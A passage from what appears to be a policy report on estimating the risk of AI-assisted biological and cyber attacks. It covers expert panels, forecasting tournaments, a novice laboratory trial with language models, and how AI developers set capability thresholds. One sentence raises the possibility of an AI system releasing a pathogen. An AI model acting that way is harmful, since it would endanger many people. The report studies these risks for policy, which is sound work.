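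Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with written reasons, after changing three of the probabilities and rewriting the reasons to match. He objected to all three. In one case they had raised 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. This result is encouraging, since reviewers often accept the numbers they are shown, but the researchers tested only one expert and had warned him that some values might be false.

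### What the pilot found

SaferAI had already tried the fifth step in its cyberattack pilot, published in March 2025. The experts estimated that a criminal group had a 30–35% chance of developing working malware with the models available at the time, compared with the 25% baseline. Murray and colleagues report estimates of 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks on the benchmark.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. Murray and colleagues chose five, which the fastest human teams had solved in anywhere from seven minutes to five and a half hours. They invited twenty experts, and seven finished, including the two whose answers they later excluded.

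The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest task, the final answers were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

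Because the groups talked separately, part of the gap may come from members persuading each other. The tasks also came in order of difficulty, and some participants said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. But the two arguments are about how much one can infer about real attacks from a puzzle, and a higher score on more puzzles would not settle that. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as trials comparing people with and without AI.

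### What carries over to biology

SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks, although Murray and colleagues believe it also suits biological and chemical weapons. The structure seems to transfer, since a biological attack also needs an attacker, a series of steps and a measurable harm, and Righetti's model has much the same form. However, the numbers from the cyberattack work can't be reused, and some steps of the method will be harder.

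Cyberattacks are common enough to provide a baseline for many parameters and to reveal a large error in an estimate within a year or two. For biological attacks, the lack of recent cases mainly puts an upper limit on the risk. Cybench tasks resemble at least part of a hacker's work, while most biology benchmarks test knowledge and leave out manual skill. Experts therefore have to infer more to get from a biology score to a parameter. Murray and colleagues also expect fewer people to understand both AI and biology than both AI and computer security.

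Extreme outcomes matter more in biology too. SaferAI's experts estimate the average damage of an attack and their uncertainty about that average, not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably underestimates the risk when a few events cause most of the harm, and advise modelling extreme events separately. A few epidemics do cause most of the harm. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

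Biological risk can also change for reasons that no AI benchmark measures, such as cheaper or simpler laboratory tools. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025), a RAND study, proposes a way to track these changes. Experts assessed how mature eight biotechnologies were and would soon become, and the researchers used their answers to examine how the technologies could lower the barriers for non-state attackers. The method is meant to show which technologies might be of greatest concern.

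Analysts could use these assessments to decide when to ask a panel for a new estimate of *L*, which would otherwise go out of date unnoticed. The assessments can't replace a probability, because attackers may not be able to use a mature technology. Del Castello and Willis recommend that later studies consult a broader variety of experts.

### Where a risk model can go wrong

A risk model covers only the routes its authors thought of. If a step has two independent routes and each works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 51% chance of completing the step. A model that lists only one route gives 30%. Over three such steps, the model gives a 2.7% chance of success, when the true figure is 13%. SaferAI's formula could include an extra term for unknown routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

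Righetti treats his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk because his model leaves out larger groups, states, and agents that don't spread between people. This is reasonable as long as the parameters he does include aren't too high. His reviewers could also raise their final totals to account for missing routes, which a formula alone would not allow.

Parameters may also depend on each other. If half of all attackers have a 90% chance of passing each of two steps and the other half have a 10% chance, the average success rate at each step is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true rate of passing both steps is 41%, because most of the attackers who pass the first step are the skilled ones.

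Righetti deals with this by defining *O* as the success rate of people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, and he raises his estimate for novices accordingly. He keeps *O* the same in the AI scenario because AI helps with planning but also gets less able people through the laboratory stage, and he judges, rather than calculates, that these effects roughly cancel. He accepts that a more formal model could link skill with willingness to try. SaferAI's method makes the success rate at each step conditional on the earlier ones, but it doesn't yet link the chance of success to the number of attackers.

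An analyst's mistakes can be correlated too. Someone who underestimates how capable novices are may also underestimate how many would try. If two parameters could each be off by a factor of ten in either direction, a simulation that treats the mistakes as independent gives a combined range of about a factor of 26 either way, but the range is a factor of 100 if the mistakes always go together. Righetti's intervals, though wide, may therefore be too narrow.

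Attackers who adapt are harder to model because they can change several parameters at once. They may abandon a biological weapon if AI makes another weapon easier. Without the assumed increase in *R*, the formula gives about 0.7% for Righetti's AI scenario instead of 1.1%. Attackers can also get around a safeguard by switching routes. If two routes have success rates of 10% and 8% and attackers always choose the better one, closing the better route completely only reduces their success rate to 8%. SaferAI's formula can represent a choice between routes, but it covers a single year with fixed probabilities, so analysts have to rerun it with new estimates to see how attackers might respond.

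Small errors can also multiply into a large one. If all six of Righetti's parameters were twice as high as they should be, the result would be 64 times too high. If each were wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5. An expert who could guess the total to within a factor of three would then do better without the model. Expecting that accuracy seems optimistic for rare attacks, since the reviewers' own estimates of the total differed widely.

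Some parameters are more uncertain than others. Righetti's range for the number of science graduates spans a factor of four, while his range for how many of them would try each year spans a factor of 100. Analysts can use a model to find the parameters whose uncertainty affects the result most, and spend their research budget on those. A laboratory trial would help estimate *L*. Righetti thinks *R* will be harder to estimate, although governments may hold information about failed plots that would narrow its range.

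## Checking panels against what happened

Expert panels, like risk models, can be wrong in ways that the people behind them can't see. One way to check a panel's forecast is to compare it with events after its deadline passes. Few panels on biological and chemical attacks are old enough for this. Organisers have also asked forecasters to predict test scores and the results of laboratory trials, which they can check much sooner.

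### A survey whose deadlines have passed

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports probabilities from 85 national security experts. In late 2004 and early 2005, Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent 132 questionnaires to people whose opinions he valued. Four questions asked for the probability of a "major" biological or chemical terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities". The last column below gives the probability of no such attack implied by the average answer.

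| Attack | Period | Average answer | Median answer | Chance of no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 5 years | 19.7% | 10% | 80% |
| Biological | 10 years | 32.6% | 20% | 67% |
| Chemical | 5 years | 20.1% | 15% | 80% |
| Chemical | 10 years | 30.5% | 15% | 70% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the attacks in the survey had happened by mid-2023, and they call the experts' predictions poor. Treating the five-year averages as attack rates, they put the probability of three five-year periods without an attack at about 50%, which they describe as no better than flipping a coin.

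That criticism is too harsh. If the experts were right, there was about a 50% chance of fifteen years without an attack, so the absence of attacks is hardly evidence against them. A coin-flipper who gave each attack a 50% chance would have had a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.04 for the average answer on a biological attack within five years.

Booker and colleagues also argue that the experts' ten-year answers were too low given their five-year answers, but the survey's averages could have come from consistent experts. The average five-year answer was 19.7%, which compounds to about 36% over ten years if the risk is steady, and the average ten-year answer was 32.6%. The ten-year average can fall below the compounded figure even when each expert is consistent, because the experts disagree with each other. If one expert gives 0% for five years and another gives 40%, their average is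 20%, which compounds to 36% over ten years. With a steady risk, their own ten-year answers should be 0% and 64%, which average 32%.

The outcome counts heavily against the most confident respondents. Four experts put the ten-year risk of a major biological attack at 97% or more, and three said a major chemical attack was certain.

The averages look worse when all the questions are taken together. Lugar also asked about nuclear explosions and "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the ten-year averages would give only a 20% chance of seeing none of them, and extending the same rates to the eighteen years up to mid-2023 would give about 5.5%. Lugar warned that the risks are not independent, which probably makes a long period without any attack more likely than these figures imply. The answers were probably too high, but the absence of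 all four kinds of attack is weaker evidence of this than four independent failed predictions would be.

### Bias or vague wording

The wording matters most for the chemical questions. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq blew up several trucks carrying chlorine, and most of the people they killed died from the explosions. In 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state. Readers could disagree about whether the chlorine bombings were a major chemical terrorist attack or whether neither event was, so an expert who had put the chance of such an attack at 100% might still claim to have been right.

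The biological forecasts can't be defended this way, because no publicly known biological attack in those ten years killed as many people as the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five.

The experts may also have been inclined to give high answers. Booker and colleagues quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggested that the people most worried about national security are the most likely to become experts in it. The survey results give this some support. Almost 79% of respondents said that their own countries spent too little on preventing the spread of these weapons, and none said too much. Almost a third named a programme that Lugar had co-founded, or one of its aims, as the world's top priority. Lugar had tried to recruit from both the political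 right and left, but experts who disagree about politics can still share his view of the danger.

Some of the high answers may instead have meant "I don't know". Booker and colleagues noticed an unusual number of answers between 50% and 59%. On the ten-year biological question, 14% of respondents chose that range, compared with 9% for the range below and 4% for the range above. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and a few such answers considerably raise the average estimate for a rare event.

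The survey's most alarming numbers were Lugar's own estimates of the combined risk from all four kinds of weapon, not answers to a survey question. He put the chance of an attack at 50% within five years, the figure Righetti quotes, and at "as much as 70%" within ten. Booker and colleagues couldn't work out where either number came from. Combining the four median answers as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so he may have rounded these, even though he advised against that calculation. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents citing the survey, of which only 14 criticised its methods or results outright.

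In December 2008, a US commission made a still vaguer forecast, quoted in *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The quoted forecast sets no minimum number of deaths. In 2013, people in the US mailed letters containing the plant toxin ricin to President Barack Obama, and nobody died. Whether the forecast came true probably depends on whether those letters count as use of a weapon of mass destruction.

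Forecasts like these can affect research as well as defence. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) argues that governments can't analyse the security risks of biological research until they know how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security, and calls that assessment "fraught with uncertainty". A government may restrict useful research for little benefit if a panel's forecast is too high, or allow work without the safeguards it needs if the forecast is too low.

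### Forecasts from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked more precise questions. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made individual forecasts, then joined teams and tried to persuade each other. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk. Williams gives the median answers of the two groups:

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
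|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| A natural pathogen does so | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| A natural pathogen does so | 1% | 0.85% |
| Expected number of biological attacks by 2050 that kill at least 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected number by 2050 that kill at least 100,000 | 0.19 | 0 |
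| Expected number of laboratory escapes by 2050 that kill at least 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The first four rows cover the period to 2100. Each expected number of attacks is the sum of separate medians for attacks by states and by other groups.

The experts expected more attacks than the superforecasters did, but no very large ones by 2050. This fits badly with their 10.25% estimate for an engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The experts may also have expected the danger to come after 2050. Some may have rounded a small expected number, such as 0.05 attacks, down to zero because attacks only occur in whole numbers.

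The forecast for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people is the easiest of these to check. The superforecasters' figure of two attacks in 28 years works out to one every 14 years. At that rate, the chance of no attack in the four years since the tournament is 75%, and at the experts' rate it is 61%. No such attack is publicly known, which fits both forecasts. Even ten years without one would have a 49% chance at the superforecasters' rate and a 30% chance at the experts'.

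The tournament also had a rule for laboratory escapes that nobody can prove. A panel of experts would estimate the probability that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and an estimate of 30% would count as 0.3 of an escape. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes a 2024 study of COVID-19's origin in which most experts thought the virus had a natural origin in animals, but roughly a fifth thought some other origin more likely than not. A yes-or-no rule would discard the minority's view. Partial counting keeps it, but scores forecasters on what experts will believe, which may differ from what happened.

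Two of the biology questions, on malaria deaths and a type of vaccine, had answers due in 2024. They can show who forecasts health statistics well, but that skill doesn't require any knowledge of terrorists.

The small number of specialists also limits what anyone can learn from the tournament. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the 3% in the table is the median of seven answers.

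### Predicting a laboratory trial

Active Site's trial of 153 novices gave forecasters a question with a clear answer within months. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had language models. Active Site had some of the models' biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment. Participants had all the materials they needed but very few instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

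Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
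| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecast of 12% for the internet-only group wasn't far off. If each participant had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast for the other group was much worse. If each participant had a 27% chance, the probability that four or fewer of the 77 would succeed is less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, so few would succeed only about 0.4% of the time.

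Virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they know the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard it is to learn without a teacher, or imagined the novices having more help than they did. The cancer researchers who were too optimistic about experiments in their own speciality made a similar mistake.

However, the evidence that the groups differed in skill is weak. The virologists' forecasts for people with language models were higher than everyone else's with a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the p-value for the internet-only forecasts was 0.179. The evidence for the superforecasters' advantage over all the experts was weaker still, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts many times, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. These results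 give some reason to include superforecasters on a panel but little reason to leave out virologists.

The trial also leaves it uncertain how much the models helped. Few people finished all three tasks, so Active Site also looked at success across individual tasks. It estimated that the models multiplied success by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so they could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with models would finish, but they may have been less wrong about whether models help at all.

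### What the forecasters changed afterwards

Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial results and answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 0.6% of the time.

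The trial result may not explain the whole fall, because the forecasters also saw each other's predictions. Their estimates of how the risk would change with future trial results moved closer together as well. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but some forecasters may have moved because they didn't want to be far from the group. Organisers could separate the two effects by showing half the panel only the trial result.

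The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk for different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. It would be 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded and 1.3% if half did, so they expected a tenfold rise in success to raise the risk about fourfold. This makes sense if they thought that many people who gained the skill would never want to use it.

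By that reasoning, one might expect forecasters who had predicted 27% and then saw 5% to cut their estimates by more than half, rather than by a third. But the result was about models from mid-2025 and the outbreak question was about 2028, so a forecaster could accept that those models were little use and still expect later ones to be dangerous. The panel did expect slow improvement, with a median prediction for people with models of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

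If the forecasters who predict trials well also judge outbreak risk well, their risk estimates deserve more attention. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and picked the best 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before they learned the results and 0.10% afterwards.

These numbers are lower than the whole panel's, but the difference is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of first answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725% among the best scorers and from 0.005% to 1% across the whole panel. Parry and colleagues say that their choice of the top 20% was arbitrary. The comparison suggests that giving more weight to the best scorers would have changed this panel's answer very little, but it doesn't show which forecasters are right about outbreaks.

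### Two errors in opposite directions

Most of the experts in FRI's 2025 study predicted that AI would match top virologists on a written test at least five years later than it did. The forecasters in the trial survey expected AI to help novices far more than it did. These errors were in opposite directions, so an analyst could not apply the same correction to every panel.

Experts can make both errors at once, underestimating how fast models improve and how hard it is for a beginner to use a model's output. A novice in the trial had to ask the right question, recognise bad advice and do the work by hand, and a model's score on the written test measures none of these skills.

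Underestimating AI on written tests may have contributed to overestimating how well novices would do in the trial. By the time of the trial survey, AI had already beaten most experts' expectations on written tests, and forecasters who had been surprised once may have been determined not to underestimate it again. Nobody has tested this, but organisers could ask forecasters to predict a model's test score and a trial result in the same session. If those who expect high scores also expect too much from novices, the mistake probably lies in how they connect test scores to trial results.

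Each link in a risk model therefore needs its own check, because a panel that accurately forecasts a test score may still estimate laboratory success poorly.

The trial result is also becoming less relevant as models improve. No published randomised trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so a panel can't yet tell whether its forecast of 7% was too low.

### From 1.5% back to 0.3%

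FRI's 2025 study had a baseline forecast of 0.3% for 2028, and its experts gave 1.5% for a world in which AI equalled top virologists. AI had reached that level before the trial survey's panel answered, but the panel's first median for 2028 was also 0.3%.

The change in the event's definition can't explain the drop. The later definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people, which should have made the number slightly higher.

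The second panel may have been less worried than the first, which could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it. The second panel included both experts and superforecasters, while the 1.5% came from experts alone, but Forecasting Research Institute researchers described the superforecasters' results in the first study as similar. About three-quarters of the second panel gave 1% or less, so its median would have been well below 1.5% even if a few members had answered differently.

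Another possible reason is that AI companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025. But when the first panel gave its low estimates with safeguards, it assumed closed model weights and mandatory screening of DNA orders, and neither was universal.

The wording of the first study's question is a more convincing explanation. Asking how a capability would change the risk leads experts to imagine rapid AI progress in general, and it may also encourage them to give a higher number, because a question about a change implies that there should be one. The second panel answered a plain question about outbreaks and may not have been thinking about the virology test.

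Organisers could test the last possibility by asking a new panel the question and reminding only half of its members that AI has passed the test. If the reminder raises the median, the wording of the question affects the forecasts.

For now, 1.5% is a poor estimate of the current risk, but that doesn't mean 0.3% is correct. The second panel badly misjudged the trial, and its estimate has not been tested against an outbreak.

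### How little a quiet decade shows

Waiting won't soon show whether the yearly chance of an event is 0.3% or 1.5%. Ten years without an event have a probability of 97% if the yearly chance is 0.3% (0.997¹⁰) and 86% if it is 1.5% (0.985¹⁰). Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would, after such a decade, give 0.3% a 53% chance of being right. Reaching 95% would take about 240 years without an event, and neither AI nor the risk will stay the same for that long.

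Righetti's yearly estimates of 0.15% and 1.0% imply a 98.5% and 90% chance, respectively, of ten years without an event, so waiting a decade would hardly test his model either.

An event would be more informative than its absence. If exactly one occurred in ten years, the person who had been undecided between 0.3% and 1.5% would now assign about 82% probability to the 1.5% estimate. But one event would be possible under either estimate, and this evidence would come only after people had been harmed.

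Forecasts can also change what happens. Lugar published his survey partly to persuade governments to secure weapons and materials. If a panel's warning leads a government to prevent an attack, the panel's forecast will look too high. A forecast can also look too high when police stop a plot and never announce it.

Organisers can test a panel's forecasts faster on events that happen often. Suppose one panel expects one arrest a year for planning a biological attack and another expects five. A year with no arrests has a probability of about 37% under the first forecast and 0.7% under the second. Counting arrests would test the panels' beliefs about how many people try to carry out such attacks, although the count also depends on how hard the police are looking.

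Laboratory trials can test beliefs about skill only if they are large enough. Telling a 7% success rate from a 5% one by the usual statistical standards would take about 2,200 people in each group. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 per group. A trial of that size could test forecasters better if they also predicted how many steps the average participant would complete, because that measure uses everyone's progress.

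## Reporting an estimate and using it in decisions

Officials and company managers usually see a panel's estimate after the panel has ended, often as a single number in someone else's summary. They can't question the experts, so they have to judge the number from what the organisers publish. They also have to decide for themselves what to do about it.

### What a report should contain

| What the organisers should publish | What readers can't tell without it |
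|---|---|
| The exact question, with its deadline, threshold and any condition | Which event the number is about |
| The dates of the answers and the AI models that existed then | Whether the estimate is out of date |
| How they recruited the panel and how many people declined | Whether the panel leans towards one view |
| Each expert's answers without names, or at least their spread | Whether the experts agreed |
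| The rule for combining answers and when they chose it | How far the result depends on the rule |
| The reasons for high and low answers, without dangerous detail | Which new evidence should change the estimate |
| Who paid, and what interests the experts and organisers have | Who gains from a high or low number |

Estimates about AI need dates because they become outdated quickly. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded from the available studies that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. In May 2025, Anthropic decided as a precaution to treat its new model, Claude Opus 4, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. Both judgements may have been reasonable at the time, but quoting the first without its date would mislead readers about current models.

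Organisers should also publish absolute numbers. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which ranked biological agents by risk using intelligence analysts' probabilities and models of the resulting harm. It normalised the results by dividing them all by the same constant. From normalised results, a reader might learn that one agent accounts for 60% of the total risk and another for 40%, but not whether the total is ten expected deaths a year or ten thousand.

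A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the assessment two years later. One chapter of that review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, recommends against normalising because it hides information that decision-makers need. It also says DHS should define its technical terms and describe the source of every input fully enough for scientific peer review. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise complained that DHS's process did not indicate how concerned to be about bioterrorism relative to other threats.

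### Correcting a headline

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, experts raised their estimate of pandemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% only for a world in which AI matched top virologists on a written test. TIME's headline about the study was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", but the experts weren't asked about today's AI.

The headline also leaves out that the question was only about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. If natural epidemics of that size had a 2% chance of happening each year (an invented figure), a fivefold rise in the human-caused risk would raise the total chance from about 2.3% to 3.5%, which is about one and a half times as high.

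A more accurate headline would be "Experts put risk of major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% in a world where AI matches top virologists". The first sentence of the article could then give the year (2028) and the threshold (100,000 deaths), and say that both figures are medians. "In a world where" is clumsier than "because", but it doesn't imply that the test result causes the extra risk.

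### From a probability to a decision

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If an epidemic has a 0.3% chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people on average, the expected harm is 1,500 deaths a year. If a new AI model raises the chance to 0.4%, it adds 500 expected deaths a year.

A company can compare those 500 deaths with a level that it or a regulator has decided to tolerate, or with the cost of a safeguard. A safeguard that halves the added risk would prevent 250 expected deaths a year. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, the safeguard is worth having if it costs less than $2 billion a year.

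Experts on viruses or terrorism have no special authority to decide how much risk is tolerable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting such thresholds through discussion among many affected groups, with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. For example, a regulator willing to tolerate 100 added deaths a year might set the limit at ten.

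Existing rules often define how much harm is serious but not how likely it has to be. California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Righetti compares his estimate of $100 billion with OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which he gives as the same amount. But his estimate is an average over possible futures, most of which have no epidemic. At the same value per death, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would do about $20 trillion of harm. That would easily count as severe, so OpenAI still has to decide what chance of such an epidemic it will accept.

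### When a wide interval matters

Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths in his scenario with more capable AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a tenth of them:

| Estimate | Expected deaths per year | Value of preventing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1,200 | $1 billion |
| Median | 14,000 | $11 billion |
| Average | About 58,000 | $46 billion |
| High end | 305,000 | $244 billion |

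The average assumes that his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The safeguard is worth having at every value in this range if it costs $500 million a year, and at none of them if it costs $500 billion. Narrowing the range wouldn't change the decision in either case, even though its ends are more than 250 times apart.

At $20 billion, the safeguard costs more than it is worth at the median but less than half of what it is worth at the average, so the decision depends on which number the government uses. A government that wants to minimise expected losses should use the average and buy the safeguard. But the average depends heavily on the most extreme outcomes, which the experts know least about. The government therefore has good reason to pay for research that could narrow the interval, or to start with a cheaper safeguard while it waits.

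### How AI developers set their thresholds

In practice, the leading developers mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording in three companies' frameworks, summarised here:

| Company and date | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | It significantly helps more capable groups, such as expert teams, do far more damage than COVID-19 |
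| OpenAI, April 2025 | It gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None published |

None of these thresholds contains a probability or calls for a panel to estimate one. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm but doesn't define how much is severe. Anthropic's framework also calls for a compelling argument that there is "no significant increase in likelihood" of catastrophic harm from individuals or small teams, but it gives no number.

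Companies may still use elicited probabilities in private. In a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) writes that FRI has advised leading AI companies on high-stakes decisions. He says he can't share most of the details because they are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which estimates the companies saw or whether the estimates affected their decisions.

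The companies have also struggled to apply capability thresholds, though these look easier to apply than probabilities. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. It also wrote that "many models already" met the literal wording of the higher one, but that this reading didn't match the risks the company had in mind. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its lower threshold without definitive evidence that it had.

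A company that treats a model as dangerous without proof is taking a sensible precaution, but it is also judging that the chance of serious harm is high enough to justify the safeguards. Raman and colleagues similarly write that capability tests can "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways".

### An attempt at a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues set out to derive minimum thresholds that every company could share and outsiders could audit. For cyberattacks and biological attacks, they start from expected harm:

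expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and adjust it for how widely the company releases the model.

For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They warn that many of their inputs are their own unverified assumptions. Most of the $68 billion would come from many small crimes, whereas the $1 billion limit in SB-53 applies to a single incident.

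The proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks doesn't depend on this calculation. A model reaches it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once under fixed test conditions. The method was supposed to start from expected harm, but it produced a capability test even in a field where data on harm are plentiful.

For biological attacks, they don't propose a threshold that anyone could apply today. Nobody has observed any of the three terms in the formula for a sophisticated modern attack. They assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm. They find no test that is still hard for current models, that other groups have validated, and that covers an attack from planning to release. They also find no published set of expert estimates, accepted by several companies, of how much AI helps at each stage.

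The best existing evidence may be too imprecise to show whether a threshold has been crossed. In Anthropic's trials, people who had Claude Opus 4.5 wrote laboratory plans that scored 1.97 times as high as those written without it, just under the company's signal level of 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so chance alone could have put the figure on either side of 2. A plan that scores twice as high also isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

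In one description of a future threshold, experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in success was above a set level, such as a doubling, and the increase came mainly from the stages that currently stop attackers.

This rule has two weaknesses. It would treat a doubling from one in a million to two in a million the same as a doubling from 1% to 2%, although the second adds ten thousand times as much risk. It would also trigger safeguards sooner for a panel that reports its uncertainty honestly than for an overconfident one. If two panels both expect AI to multiply the chance of success by 1.3, but their 90th percentiles are 1.6 and 2.5, only the second triggers safeguards. A company could therefore avoid the threshold by choosing overconfident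 experts, which is a good reason to score the experts on seed questions first.

Righetti could estimate the risk from the same kind of evidence because he was trying to inform a judgement and could publish a very wide interval. Two auditors applying a common threshold have to reach the same answer, but two biology panels could easily differ tenfold. Anterola and colleagues are right that the evidence is too thin for a common threshold. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is now working on the missing estimates for the EU's AI rules, with SaferAI in charge of risk modelling. Chemical attacks would need separate work, since the paper doesn't model them.

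### Can numbers describe attackers who adapt?

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), which criticised DHS's normalised results, also criticised mathematical mistakes and models with "fidelity far exceeding existing data". The committee objected most to DHS treating terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities, because real attackers watch the defences and respond. It advised against using DHS's assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected these faults.

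An invented example shows why fixed probabilities can mislead. Suppose 70% of attackers would choose weapon A, which kills 1,000 people, and 30% would choose weapon B, which kills 800. The average attack kills 940. A vaccine then cuts the deaths from A to 100. With fixed probabilities, the average falls to 310, so the vaccine appears to save 630 lives per attack. But if every attacker who would have used A switches to B, the average is 800 and the vaccine saves only 140.

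The committee suggested models in which attackers choose whatever would do the most expected damage. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) called this assumption unrealistic because terrorists don't know which choice would do so, and even the US government can't always predict it. DHS also said its analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated probabilities. It cited a poll of risk experts who found elicited probabilities reasonable, or at worst debatable.

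Even a careful estimate based on terrorists' aims today can be wrong once the government buys a vaccine. But assuming that attackers always make the most harmful choice is also doubtful. Organisers can instead ask the panel what share of attackers would choose B if the government announced the vaccine. If the panel says 65%, the average attack kills 555 people and the vaccine saves 385.

The committee also wanted numbers, although the dispute is often remembered as being about whether to use them at all. It recommended using elicitation alongside models of terrorists' decisions. To keep the assessment simple, it wanted experts to give single probabilities instead of whole distributions. Single probabilities are enough to calculate expected harm if the parameters are independent, but they don't show whether the uncertainty could reverse a decision.

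The charge of false precision is strongest against elaborate models and weaker against a simple estimate published with its interval. The committee called the detail in DHS's smallpox model "illusory" because so many of its inputs were uncertain. Replacing an interval of "0.02% to 1.4%" with "low" doesn't remove any uncertainty, and two officials could take "low" to mean very different things.

### Can whoever pays steer the result?

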